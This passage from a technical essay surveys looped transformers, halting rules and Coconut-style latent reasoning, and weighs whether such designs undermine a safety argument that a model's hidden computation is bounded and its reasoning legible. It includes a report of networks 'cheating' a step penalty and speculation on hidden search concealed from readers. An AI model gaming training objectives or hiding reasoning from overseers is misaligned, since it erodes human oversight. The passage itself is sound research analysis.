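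In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all tokens exit at loop two or three, depending on the threshold, and practically none at loop one. Most tokens exit at the same depth as the token before them. Mishra and colleagues attribute this lack of variation to the way training compares each token's exit distribution with a uniform prior, which penalizes every token, easy or hard, unless it spreads its probability evenly over all four loops. Their remedy is to compare only the average over a batch with the prior. An easy token can then exit at loop one and a hard one at loop four, as long as the average stays close to even.

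Ouro's released code doesn't save any computation either. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, reports that it runs all four loops for every token and then selects which loop's state to read out, as the imaginary 48-layer replacement above would. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the KV cache. A later token on its fourth loop attends to the fourth-loop keys and values of earlier tokens, so the model has to compute them even for tokens that have already exited. When Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the deepest keys and values available instead, they cut the average depth by up to 30 percent with little or no loss of accuracy.

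*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses a router, a small learned component, to decide how many passes each token gets. With token-choice routing, the router sets this number for each token at the start. With expert-choice routing, it ranks the tokens before each pass and lets only a fixed share continue. The number of passes a token gets then depends on its rank among the other tokens as well as its own difficulty, while the total computation hardly varies.

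Hardware gives developers a reason to keep caps low. A server processes many users' tokens in one batch, and tokens that need different numbers of loops cannot all go through the same pass. In *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a scheduler that regroups tokens between loops. On Ouro, it achieved up to 99 percent of the speedup they estimated to be available. But a cache with separate entries for every loop must still reserve space for the maximum number of loops, even if few tokens use them all.

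### Predicting whether another loop will help

*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains its halting rule on a more direct signal. The researchers froze the weights of Qwen3 language models and added components that let three middle layers run repeatedly. A halting head reads the state after each loop and predicts whether to continue. To create its training labels, they decoded each training example at several depths. The label is "continue" if some deeper loop lowers the loss by more than a set margin, and "stop" otherwise.

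On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 56.9 percent with an average of 2.04 loops. The best fixed number of loops was two, which scored 54.7 percent. Accuracy fell to 53.6 percent at eight loops and 47.5 percent at sixteen.

RecurTrace ran the same number of loops on almost every problem. Wang and colleagues set a minimum of two, and the model stopped there on 97.3 percent of the 2,400 problems. On the remaining 65 or so, further loops changed 56 answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, which accounts for the whole gain over always running two loops. Without the minimum, the head mostly stopped after one loop.

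The older rules, ACT and PonderNet, did worse in this setting. When Wang and colleagues trained them on the same frozen model, both stopped after one loop on every problem, at every penalty strength tried. They caution that this result comes from adding the rules to a finished model and does not refute either method in its original use. PonderNet-style halting can also be unstable when a network learns it from the start. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that in experiments on binary addition, the rule often collapsed towards an almost fixed depth, and that a rule trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate and more stable.

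### Stopping when the state settles

A network can also do without a learned halting rule and stop when further steps no longer change its state. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, use this test in what they call Attractor Models. A standard transformer proposes an output vector, and a smaller network *T* refines it repeatedly. If *y* is the current vector, refinement stops when

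‖*T*(*y*) − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ < tolerance

or when the model reaches a maximum number of steps. In other words, it stops when another step would move the vector by only a tiny fraction of its length.

This test can keep a network running long after it has found its answer. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied small networks that solve puzzles by looping. Close to a solution, part of the state often swings back and forth, and each swing is smaller than the last by some factor *r*. They prove that if this is the slowest part of the motion to fade, it sets the pace for the rest of the state as well. The number of steps to come within a distance δ of the solution is then roughly

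log(1/δ) / log(1/*r*)

For a δ of 0.001, that is about 66 steps if *r* is 0.9 and about 690 if *r* is 0.99, even though the problem can be equally hard in both cases.

Park and Rusch found that damping the swings before the answer had settled made the answer worse. Instead, they designed a network in which certain rotations of the state cannot affect the answer, and a halting test that ignores those rotations. On hard Sudoku puzzles, its median run was 27 steps, compared with 122 for an earlier network that halts only once its whole state has settled. The longest 5 percent of runs took at least 865 steps, compared with 3,769 for the earlier network. When the new network halted, it was wrong 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for the earlier one.

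These experiments capped Sudoku runs at 35,000 steps, but the length of nearly every run depended on the puzzle and on how the network's state settled, not on the cap. These are puzzle-solving networks of about seven million parameters, and no language model described here comes close to that range of run lengths.

| Design | When it stops | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Halting values add up to 0.99 | 100 steps in most experiments |
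| Universal Transformer | The same test, at each position | A preset maximum |
| PonderNet | A random draw with a learned probability | Needed in training, optional afterwards |
| Ouro | Exit probabilities add up to a threshold | 4 loops |
| RecurTrace | The head predicts little gain from another loop | A preset maximum |
| Attractor Models | The state almost stops changing | A preset maximum |
| Park and Rusch's network | The state almost stops changing, apart from rotations | 35,000 steps on Sudoku |

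### Do harder inputs get more steps?

On artificial tasks with a known number of steps, these networks usually compute for longer when the problem requires more steps. Graves's most efficient networks for adding numbers took about one more step for each extra digit. On questions about short stories, the Universal Transformer averaged 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. But some of Graves's networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single logic gate, the easiest case in that task.

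In ordinary text, the number of steps need not match how hard the next character is to predict. Graves's networks took more steps at spaces between words and more still at commas and full stops, but no more than usual on random identification numbers, which are almost impossible to predict. More computation would not have helped with those numbers. A halting rule trained to reduce error learns to take another step where that reduces error enough to justify the extra computation, so a network may take as few steps on an unpredictable input as on an easy one.

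Language models show a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues called a problem hard if RecurTrace got it wrong after one loop. At RecurTrace's best setting, hard problems got only 0.06 more loops on average than easy ones. With a lower threshold for continuing, the gap rose to 0.6. Pagadala also cites Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), who studied eight looped models and found that in most of them, the large majority of generated tokens already had their final top prediction after the first loop. Ouro's gate fired several loops later.

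A halting rule can give harder inputs more computation and still be a poor rule. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. The learned gates ran more loops on longer expressions. But models trained without a gate, which stopped once their top answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up, reached 95 percent accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops, while the best simple gate with the same prior needed 2.8. The comparison was closer on Ouro, where a simple threshold was more accurate than the trained gate in five of twelve pairings of a model with a benchmark and used fewer loops in seven.

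### Is halting a choice?

Graves compares the network's trade-off between accuracy and speed to that of a person under time pressure. In ACT, the training loss makes this trade-off. The trained network doesn't contain the time penalty τ or compare a short run with a long one. It adds up numbers until they pass a threshold, which makes it more like a thermostat than an inner optimizer. Halting would look like a small piece of agency if the network itself weighed the costs and benefits of further computation against its own goals.

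RecurTrace's head comes closer to a decision because it predicts whether more computation will help, but it does so with a single weighted sum over an average of the model's hidden states. Pagadala's results also suggest that such a prediction need not be sophisticated. On Ouro, a trained probe had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained test of how much the answer probabilities had changed since the last loop. On a benchmark not used to develop it, the probe stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. The probe saved more computation than Ouro's own gate when Pagadala chose the thresholds under a strict limit on lost accuracy, but less when the limit was looser.

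Halting rules bear on inner optimization because a search inside the network could use one, even if the rule itself is not an agent. Halting values depend on the hidden state, and a search running in that state could keep them low until it had found something. This matters for premise 1 because the network's internal state can influence how long it runs, even if the rule that reads the state is trivial.

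### What a penalty on steps limits

Under a time penalty, training can still favor extra steps if they reduce the error enough. If τ is 0.001, a hundred additional steps on some input add 0.1 to the penalty, so training will tend to preserve them if they reduce the error on that input by more than 0.1. If only one input in 10,000 needs them, they raise the average penalty by just 0.00001. A network can therefore have a low average number of steps and still run for very long on a few inputs.

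The penalty also applies only to what the loss measures. In a footnote, Graves describes networks trained to minimise the expected number of steps instead of the actual number. They learned to "cheat" by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero, and halting much later. Suppose the first value is 0.98 and the network halts at step twelve. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 12, or about 1.2, though the network has run for twelve. The last step's state vector would get only 2 percent of the weight in the average, but the networks made their late state vectors large enough to dominate it.

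Training can also reduce the number of steps while preserving what they accomplished. In Attractor Models, the first proposal moved closer to the final answer as training went on, until Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the refinement loop with little loss. Graves suspected that networks under a higher penalty on steps in the odd-or-even task had learned to process larger chunks of the vector at each step. These results don't show whether such a penalty would also discourage scheming.

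No penalty applies after training ends. PonderNet took more steps on vectors longer than any it had trained on, as intended, but nothing in the method restricts such growth to useful cases. Only a cap limits every run, because the program that runs the loop enforces it regardless of the hidden state. Ouro's cap of four loops leaves little room for a long serial search within one token, but Park and Rusch's cap of 35,000 cut off their network on only 2 percent of the Sudoku puzzles.

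## Looped transformers: repeating the same layers

A 24-layer transformer normally has 24 sets of weights, and each token's vector passes through every set once. A looped transformer stores fewer sets and reuses them. Suppose a model stores six layers and feeds the output of layer 6 back into layer 1, so that each vector makes four passes before reaching the output matrix. The vector goes through 24 layer applications, but the model stores only a quarter of the layer weights. The vectors entering layer 1 on the second pass have changed, so the same matrices produce new queries, keys and values, and attention can combine what the first pass computed at different tokens.

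Looping saves memory for weights but not computation. Four passes through six layers take as many operations, and as many serial steps, as one pass through 24 layers. The KV cache is normally no smaller either, because each pass stores its own keys and values. Looping matters for premise 1 of the fixed-compute argument mainly because part of the depth is set by a number in the program that runs the model, rather than by how many layers the developers trained.

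### The parts of Huginn

Huginn was the first language model with this design to reach billions of parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers, in three groups. The first two layers are the prelude, the next four are the recurrent block, and the last two are the coda. Only the recurrent block repeats. With *r* loops, the model computes

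*e* = prelude(input)

*s*₀ = random noise

*s*ᵢ = block(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *r*

prediction = coda(*s*ᵣ)

For the text "Thanks for all the", the prelude turns each of the four tokens into a vector *e* of 5,280 numbers. The model then draws a random starting state of the same size for each token. Before every pass, it puts the current state and *e* side by side, and a learned matrix compresses the 10,560 numbers back to 5,280. The four layers of the block turn the result into the next state. After the last pass, the coda converts the final state at "the" into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, a vector goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

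Geiping and colleagues explain the repeated use of *e* (input injection) by comparing the block to gradient descent. A program that fits a curve to data through small corrections needs the data to compute each one. The random starting state has a related purpose, which is to push the model to learn a process that ends in the same place wherever it begins, so that the result depends on the input.

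The comparison is suggestive because gradient descent is an optimizer, and a looped block could naturally represent an optimizer as a single correction step that the model applies repeatedly. We can't tell from the design whether Huginn learned anything like that.

Later experiments support input injection more than the random start. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, added these features one at a time to looped models with 730 million parameters. Input injection raised scores on two programming tests by four to five points and lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6. Starting from noise instead of *e* raised two of ten scores by more than a point and lowered four.

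### Training with a random number of loops

If a model always trained with 32 loops, it might give sensible answers only after exactly 32. Geiping and colleagues therefore drew the number of loops at random during training:

*τ* ~ Normal(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 1/2

*r* = Poisson(*e*^*τ*) + 1

where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms. The average is about 32 loops. Most draws are lower, but by this formula roughly one in twenty is above 64.

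Such long runs would normally take too much memory, because backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to the error, needs the stored results of every step of the calculation. Geiping and colleagues backpropagated through only the last eight passes, so memory use did not depend on *r*. The prelude still gets a training signal because *e* enters each of those passes.

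With this shortcut, called truncated backpropagation, training on a 32-loop run doesn't directly adjust what the block does in the first 24 loops. Those passes improve only because they use the same weights as the last eight. Training therefore does little to directly reinforce a long internal search whose early steps help only twenty passes later.

Two failed training runs show that a model with a loop may not learn to use it. In the first, the states at all positions became almost identical, and learning stalled. In the second, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so the model predicted text equally well after one loop and after 32. The third run, which used different normalisation and a lower learning rate, succeeded. It covered about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

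### Gains from extra loops

Huginn improves with more loops on most benchmarks, but by very different amounts. These scores are percentages of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 percent on WinoGrande and 25 percent on the other tests.

| Benchmark | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
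| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

Extra loops also helped on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where Huginn with written working solved none at one loop and 42 percent at 32. The results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues write that accuracy is near its peak at eight loops, but their table shows it rising from 45 percent at eight to 65 percent at 32.

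To measure how much recurrence contributed to Huginn's performance, its developers trained a second model with the same layers and data but only one pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 2.2 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 10.2 percent for Huginn at the same stage. This is good evidence that the extra passes help. But Huginn used far more computation per token, so the comparison doesn't show whether repeating four layers is better than having more layers.

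Training Huginn took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same text. With that computation, it roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, and did better at mathematics. A later version of OLMo, OLMo 2, was well ahead of both.

The most interesting result for the fixed-compute argument is that the useful amount of serial computation grew with the amount of material to process, though only up to the average loop count in training. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt held only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

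### Loops that grow with the input

A transformer with a fixed number of loops, however large, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that this changes if the number of loops grows with the input length *n*, even as slowly as log₂ *n*. Such a model can track the five cups through any number of instructions by pairing neighbouring instructions, one round per loop.

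Their construction also shows that sharing weights can require more layer applications. The looped model needs eight layers per round and nine more at the end, or 89 layer applications for the ten rounds that an input of 1,024 tokens takes. A stack with separate weights needs four layers per round and five more, or 45 in total. Each layer in the stack can have its round number built into its weights. The looped layers are the same in every round, so they have to compute which positions should take part, using division with remainder.

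A second theorem comes closer to what people usually mean by search. The input is a map of points and the direct links between them, and the model has to determine whether a route leads from one point to another. The first loop finds all pairs of points within two links of each other. Two points are within four links if some midpoint is within two links of both, so the second loop can find those pairs. Each further loop doubles the distance, so ten loops are enough for a map of a thousand points.

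The model checks every pair of points through every possible midpoint at once, rather than trying one route after another. This takes *n*³ blank tokens as working space, so a map of a thousand points would need a billion. The theorem also assumes that some attention heads can look at later tokens, which ordinary language models don't allow. The construction is far-fetched as a description of what Huginn might do, but it shows how much the extra depth from a few more rounds can add when width is plentiful.

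A transformer that runs log *n* loops can solve problems believed to lie outside TC⁰, whereas one that writes about log *n* intermediate tokens remains within it. Each loop updates the states at all positions, while a written token adds only one symbol.

Even so, log *n* loops are probably not enough for many problems that computers solve routinely. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that they could not evaluate a large circuit of logic gates unless all polynomial-time problems can be solved very quickly in parallel, which few researchers believe. The same is true of planning in Markov decision processes. For these problems, the number of loops would have to grow much faster.

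Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model with scratch space can simulate *T* steps of chain of thought in *T* loops. A transformer can solve every problem in P with a chain of thought of polynomial length, so a looped model could in principle solve the same problems in a polynomial number of loops without writing out any steps. The part of premise 4 that relies on people being able to read the search would then fail.

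Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how depth affects the cup problem, using ordinary transformers, in which each layer has its own weights. In networks of 6 to 24 layers, doubling the number of instructions a network could track took about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven instructions. Training found solutions that used close to the theoretical number of layers, but these networks had no loops, so the experiment doesn't show whether training a looped network would work as well.

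### What "Turing complete" assumes

Writers sometimes describe looped transformers as Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a computer can. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this property to the Universal Transformer "under certain conditions". Both the number of loops and the memory must be unlimited, and the memory condition is easy to overlook.

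A looped transformer keeps its intermediate results in the states at its token positions. Huginn has 5,280 numbers per token, so at 16 bits per number, a text of 1,000 tokens gives it about 84 million bits, or ten megabytes, of working memory. A calculation that needs more than that can't run there, however many loops the model makes. To simulate every computer, the model would need numbers of unlimited precision or an unlimited supply of blank positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems require much less, only precision that grows with log *n*.

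Real models are therefore not Turing complete, but this is little reassurance about inner optimization, because ten megabytes is plenty for a long search. The number of loops is the more important limit, and it is small in current language models.

### Two loops or four

Ouro, from ByteDance, has a simpler design than Huginn, with no separate prelude or coda and no input injection. It sends each vector through the whole stack four times. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, reports that the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and performs 192 layer applications per token. That is deeper than Huginn at 32 loops.

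Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested the smaller version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 67.4 percent with four loops, compared with 66.3 percent for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters. Four passes through a 1.4-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one pass through a model several times larger, so looping mainly saves memory.

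Other developers have settled on fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, sends its input through 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that a third pass brought small gains but made training slower and less stable.

LoopCoder-v2 gives the most striking evidence for a single extra pass. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter programming models from scratch on 18 trillion tokens each. The models differed only in the number of passes, and each used the same number in testing as in training. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real faults in software projects, and in the other tests it has to write programs.

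| Passes | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0 | 27.4 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 35.4 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 76.8 |

The drop after two passes is probably due more to this design than to looping in general. To save time, LoopCoder-v2 runs passes for neighbouring tokens in parallel. A token's second pass starts from its own embedding plus the first-pass state of the token before it, so it never gets its own earlier state back directly. Yang, Guo and colleagues estimate that this mismatch does about the same harm on every pass, while the benefit of another pass shrinks. Ordinary loops don't have this mismatch, and Ouro works well with four passes.

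In their results, the second pass added 8 points on LiveCodeBench. Training the two-pass model to write out its reasoning as well added another 27, bringing the score to 62.3. They report that written reasoning did not help the one-pass model on such tasks, so the two kinds of extra computation seem to work best together.

### The cost of sharing weights

A looped model with 20 layer applications and an ordinary model with 20 layers have the same depth, and if they are equally wide they do almost the same amount of work per token. The ordinary model has more weights to store what it learns. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much this matters by training 116 small models at that depth, with one, two, four or eight passes. They fitted one formula to all of them:

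loss = *E* + *A* × (*N*_once + *r*^φ × *N*_loop)^−α + *B* × *D*^−β

Here *N*_once is the number of parameters used once per token, *N*_loop is the number in the repeated block, *r* is the number of passes and *D* is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The most important is the exponent φ, which measures how much repeating the block helps. Repeating a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

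The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a likely range of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes through a block were equivalent to about 4^0.46, or 1.9, separate blocks. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

The exponent depends on how developers train and connect the loop. It fell to 0.38 with truncated backpropagation, the shortcut that Huginn used. This drop is consistent with the concern that early passes learn too little. The exponent rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues gave the state two parallel channels between passes and let the model mix them.

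Because all these models had the same depth, φ measures the value of separate weights, not of more serial steps. A low φ therefore doesn't mean that extra loops are bad at carrying out long calculations. The scaling law for Parcae, a looped design from 2026, instead holds the number of parameters fixed, so each extra loop adds depth and compute.

Predicting text also benefits from stored knowledge, while reasoning may depend more on depth. Saunshi and colleagues found this pattern when they compared a 12-layer model looped twice with an ordinary 24-layer model of about a billion parameters. The looped model was worse at predicting text and recalling facts. Without supporting documents, it answered 9.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 11.2 percent for the ordinary model. But it solved 34.3 percent of mathematics word problems, compared with 29.3 percent for the ordinary model.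 In a simpler test, a single layer could add 32 three-digit numbers almost perfectly when looped twelve times, but got practically none right when used once.

The reasoning advantage of looped models is not well established. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematics word problems, although their models may have been too small to show one. Huang and colleagues compared models with 112 layer applications, and the ordinary stack scored 47.6 percent on MATH500, against 27.4 percent for a Huginn-style model with eight passes and 20.8 percent for an Ouro-style model with four.

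The gap nearly closed in a second set of models, in which each layer had 25 alternative feedforward networks and routed each token to two of them. With a quarter of the ordinary stack's parameters, the Huginn-style version tied with it on MATH500 and beat it on GSM8K by 83.6 percent to 80.8, but the ordinary stack led on seven of the ten benchmarks. Huang and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so small differences may be due to chance.

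### Beyond the trained loop count

Ouro gets worse at harder problems when it runs more loops than it had in training. If looping gave a model an open-ended budget, the extra loops should keep helping. Yang, Han and colleagues ran the 1.4-billion-parameter version at two, four and eight loops and averaged its accuracy over their five sets of mathematics problems. They also ran two versions trained further on such problems, one with an added penalty for unstable loops.

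| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary further training | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Further training with stability penalty | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

Small one-layer networks trained on addition helped to explain the decline. The way they failed depended largely on where the layer rescales its vectors, a step called normalisation. If the layer rescales only the input to each of its parts, every pass adds to the state and nothing limits its size, so it grows until the weights no longer handle it properly. If the layer rescales the state itself, the state stays bounded but tends to settle where it gives wrong answers. Training with a random number of loops let some of these networks keep their accuracy far beyond the trained range, though the states still drifted.

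The stability penalty acts on what happens to a small disturbance in the state. Call the disturbance *v* and the change it causes after one more pass *Jv*, where *J* is the matrix of the block's sensitivities. If repeated passes shrink every small disturbance, the state will settle near a fixed point. The training loss is

loss = 0.9 × prediction error + 0.1 × ‖*Jv*‖²

where *v* is an estimate of the direction in which disturbances grow fastest. With this penalty, a small network added four-digit numbers with 100 percent accuracy at every loop count tested. Parcae's rule for injecting the input works towards the same end. As Huang and colleagues use it, the rule multiplies the old state by factors below one before each pass, so that old content fades unless the block renews it.

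Stability makes extra loops harmless but not necessarily useful. Once the state reaches a fixed point, further loops don't change it. The addition problems were all the same length, so they didn't require more steps when the model ran 50 loops instead of 10. On the mathematics problems, even the stabilised Ouro did best at four loops, the number it was trained to use.

Huginn tolerates changes in loop count better, probably because the count varied randomly during training. A version with averaged weights solved 47 percent of GSM8K problems at 64 loops. But training had included some runs of that length, so this is a weak test of extrapolation.

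### A larger constant

In the language models above, looping makes the number of serial steps per token larger without making it open-ended.

| Model | Layers stored | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 |
| Ouro 2.6B, 4 loops | 48 | 192 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 8 | 132 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 8 | 260 |

Premise 1 therefore still holds for a model with *k* loops, but with a higher limit on computation. It would fail outright only if the number of loops grew with the problem and the later loops kept doing useful work. Any program can meet the first condition. On present evidence, language models don't meet the second for long. As loops are added, Ouro eventually gets worse, and Huginn mostly levels off by around 32 loops.

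This finding applies to current training methods and may not last. The puzzle-solving networks of Park and Rusch, which ran for hundreds or thousands of steps on some Sudoku grids, show that a small looped network can learn to keep running until it finishes a puzzle. Retraining a language model can also take little compute. Yang, Han and colleagues removed much of Ouro's loss of accuracy at eight loops with only one pass through 400,000 examples on four graphics processors. A safety argument that depends on a model being unable to use more loops would need rechecking after every such round of training.

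The loop count is also much easier to raise than the layer count. Anyone running Huginn can change one setting from 32 to 64 loops and nearly double its depth, whereas doubling the depth of an ordinary transformer means adding layers and training their weights. An argument about what a looped model can't compute in one forward pass therefore has to state the number of loops, and a test at 32 loops doesn't show how the same weights behave at 64.

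At equal depth, though, looping doesn't let a model compute anything extra. An ordinary 132-layer stack with the same width and architecture could compute anything that Huginn computes in 32 loops, because its layers could repeat the same weights. If 132 serial layers are enough for a dangerous search, the ordinary stack is as worrying as Huginn.

Training may find such a search more easily in a looped transformer than in an ordinary one. A loop can learn a repeated step once and reuse it, while an ordinary stack has to learn the step separately in each layer that performs it. Geiping and colleagues chose few parameters and a lot of computation partly in the hope that the model would learn general strategies instead of memorising answers. If that works, it could favour inner search as well as better arithmetic.

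An ordinary stack can pick up some of the same tendency. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The blocks ended up with nearly parallel weights, so the model came close to applying the same four layers six times, though it had no loop and its depth was fixed. It predicted text as well as it did without the penalty, and its score on mathematics word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent.

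## Hidden states carried from one token to the next

Looping gives a model more steps before each token, but the count restarts at the next token. After Ouro or Huginn outputs a token, it discards the final hidden vector, and the next token enters the first layer as a plain embedding. Other designs keep that vector and feed it back into the first layer at the next token. A calculation can then continue from one token to the next, so hidden computation can grow with the length of the output, even in a model with a fixed number of layers and no loops. Premise 2 of the fixed-compute argument, that late results return to early layers only through sampled tokens, is false for such a model.

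Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that returning the hidden vector to the model need not lengthen its longest chain of steps, because an ordinary transformer's chain already runs through every token it writes. It changes what can pass along that chain. In their model, 1,536 numbers return along with each token. A hidden calculation can therefore continue across tokens without being put into words, and its length depends only on how long the developers let the model run.

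### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known design of this kind, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). After the question, a marker token switches the model into latent mode. The last layer produces a hidden vector *h* at the marker, as it would in any transformer. An ordinary model would turn *h* into probabilities and sample a word. Coconut skips that and uses *h* itself as the next input:

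written reasoning: next input = embedding of a word sampled from *h*

Coconut: next input = *h*

The next pass produces another hidden vector, which is also fed back as input, and this repeats until a second marker switches the model back to words. Hao and colleagues call each vector fed back this way a continuous thought. They used GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers. With six continuous thoughts, those 12 layers run seven times in a row with no word in between.

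Hao and colleagues tried letting a small classifier decide when to end the latent mode, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that in their main experiments. With a fixed number of thoughts, the model is still a shallow circuit. It would be open-ended only if the number of thoughts grew with the problem.

Training starts from questions with written solutions. If a solution has the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the model first learns to write all three. In the next stage, one or two thoughts replace the first step and the model learns to write the other two steps. Further stages replace the second step and then the third, until only the answer remains in words. The loss covers only the remaining words, so a thought has no target of its own, and training shapes it through its effect on what follows.

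Hao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives rules such as "every dax is a wug" and "every wug is a blicket", and the model must work out which category an individual belongs to. ProsQA, the harder set, has many dead ends. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| GPT-2 trained with | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
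|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut, without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| The stages, with pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| The stages, with no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut scores almost nine points lower than written reasoning on arithmetic, though it generates about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the arithmetic comparison on a bigger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and found a larger gap, with written reasoning at 59.4 percent and Coconut at 35.7.

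On ProsQA, Coconut scores almost 20 points higher than written reasoning, but the bottom two rows of the table make it doubtful that the returned vectors are the cause. Replacing the thoughts with pause tokens, which are filler that carries no result back to the first layer, gives about the same score, and removing the thoughts altogether lowers it by only 1.5 points. Most of the gain seems to come from the staged training. Returning the hidden vector clearly helped only on arithmetic, where it scored ten points higher than pause tokens.

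### The claim that one thought holds several paths

Hao and colleagues examined the ProsQA model by interrupting it after each thought and making it continue in words. In one puzzle, the most likely next category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33, and three others were in contention. After two thoughts, the model gave "rorpus" a probability of 0.87. "Rorpus" can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so the model cannot have committed to "lempus" after the first thought.

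"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" concludes that a thought in Coconut can encode several possible next steps, and that the model performs something like a breadth-first search, extending every route by one step before taking any of them further. The paper also interprets the probabilities the model assigns to these steps as an implicit value function, an estimate of how promising each branch is. If this interpretation is right, Coconut has much of what an inner optimizer needs, namely a set of options and a score for each.

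Theory supports the possibility. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied a map of *n* points joined by one-way links, where the model has to say which of two points a traveller can reach from a given start. In their construction, the thought after *c* steps is, up to a scaling factor,

thought(*c*) = sum of the embeddings of all points within *c* links of the start

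On the next pass, attention finds every link that starts at a point in the sum and adds the point where that link ends. A two-layer transformer solves the problem in *D* such steps, where *D* is the greatest distance between two connected points. The best known method for written reasoning takes on the order of *n*² steps, because each written token stands for only one point. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many.

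The construction needs a wide hidden vector to achieve this speed. Every vocabulary item gets an embedding at right angles to all the others, and the vector has room for three embeddings side by side, so a map of a thousand points requires more than 3,000 numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer uses blank tokens instead of this extra width.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts, and it beat a 12-layer model with written reasoning. Its thoughts came to hold several points at once, though the training data showed only the best route. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified model, whose preference for matching links stays bounded during training, so no single route crowds out the rest.

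### Removing the thoughts

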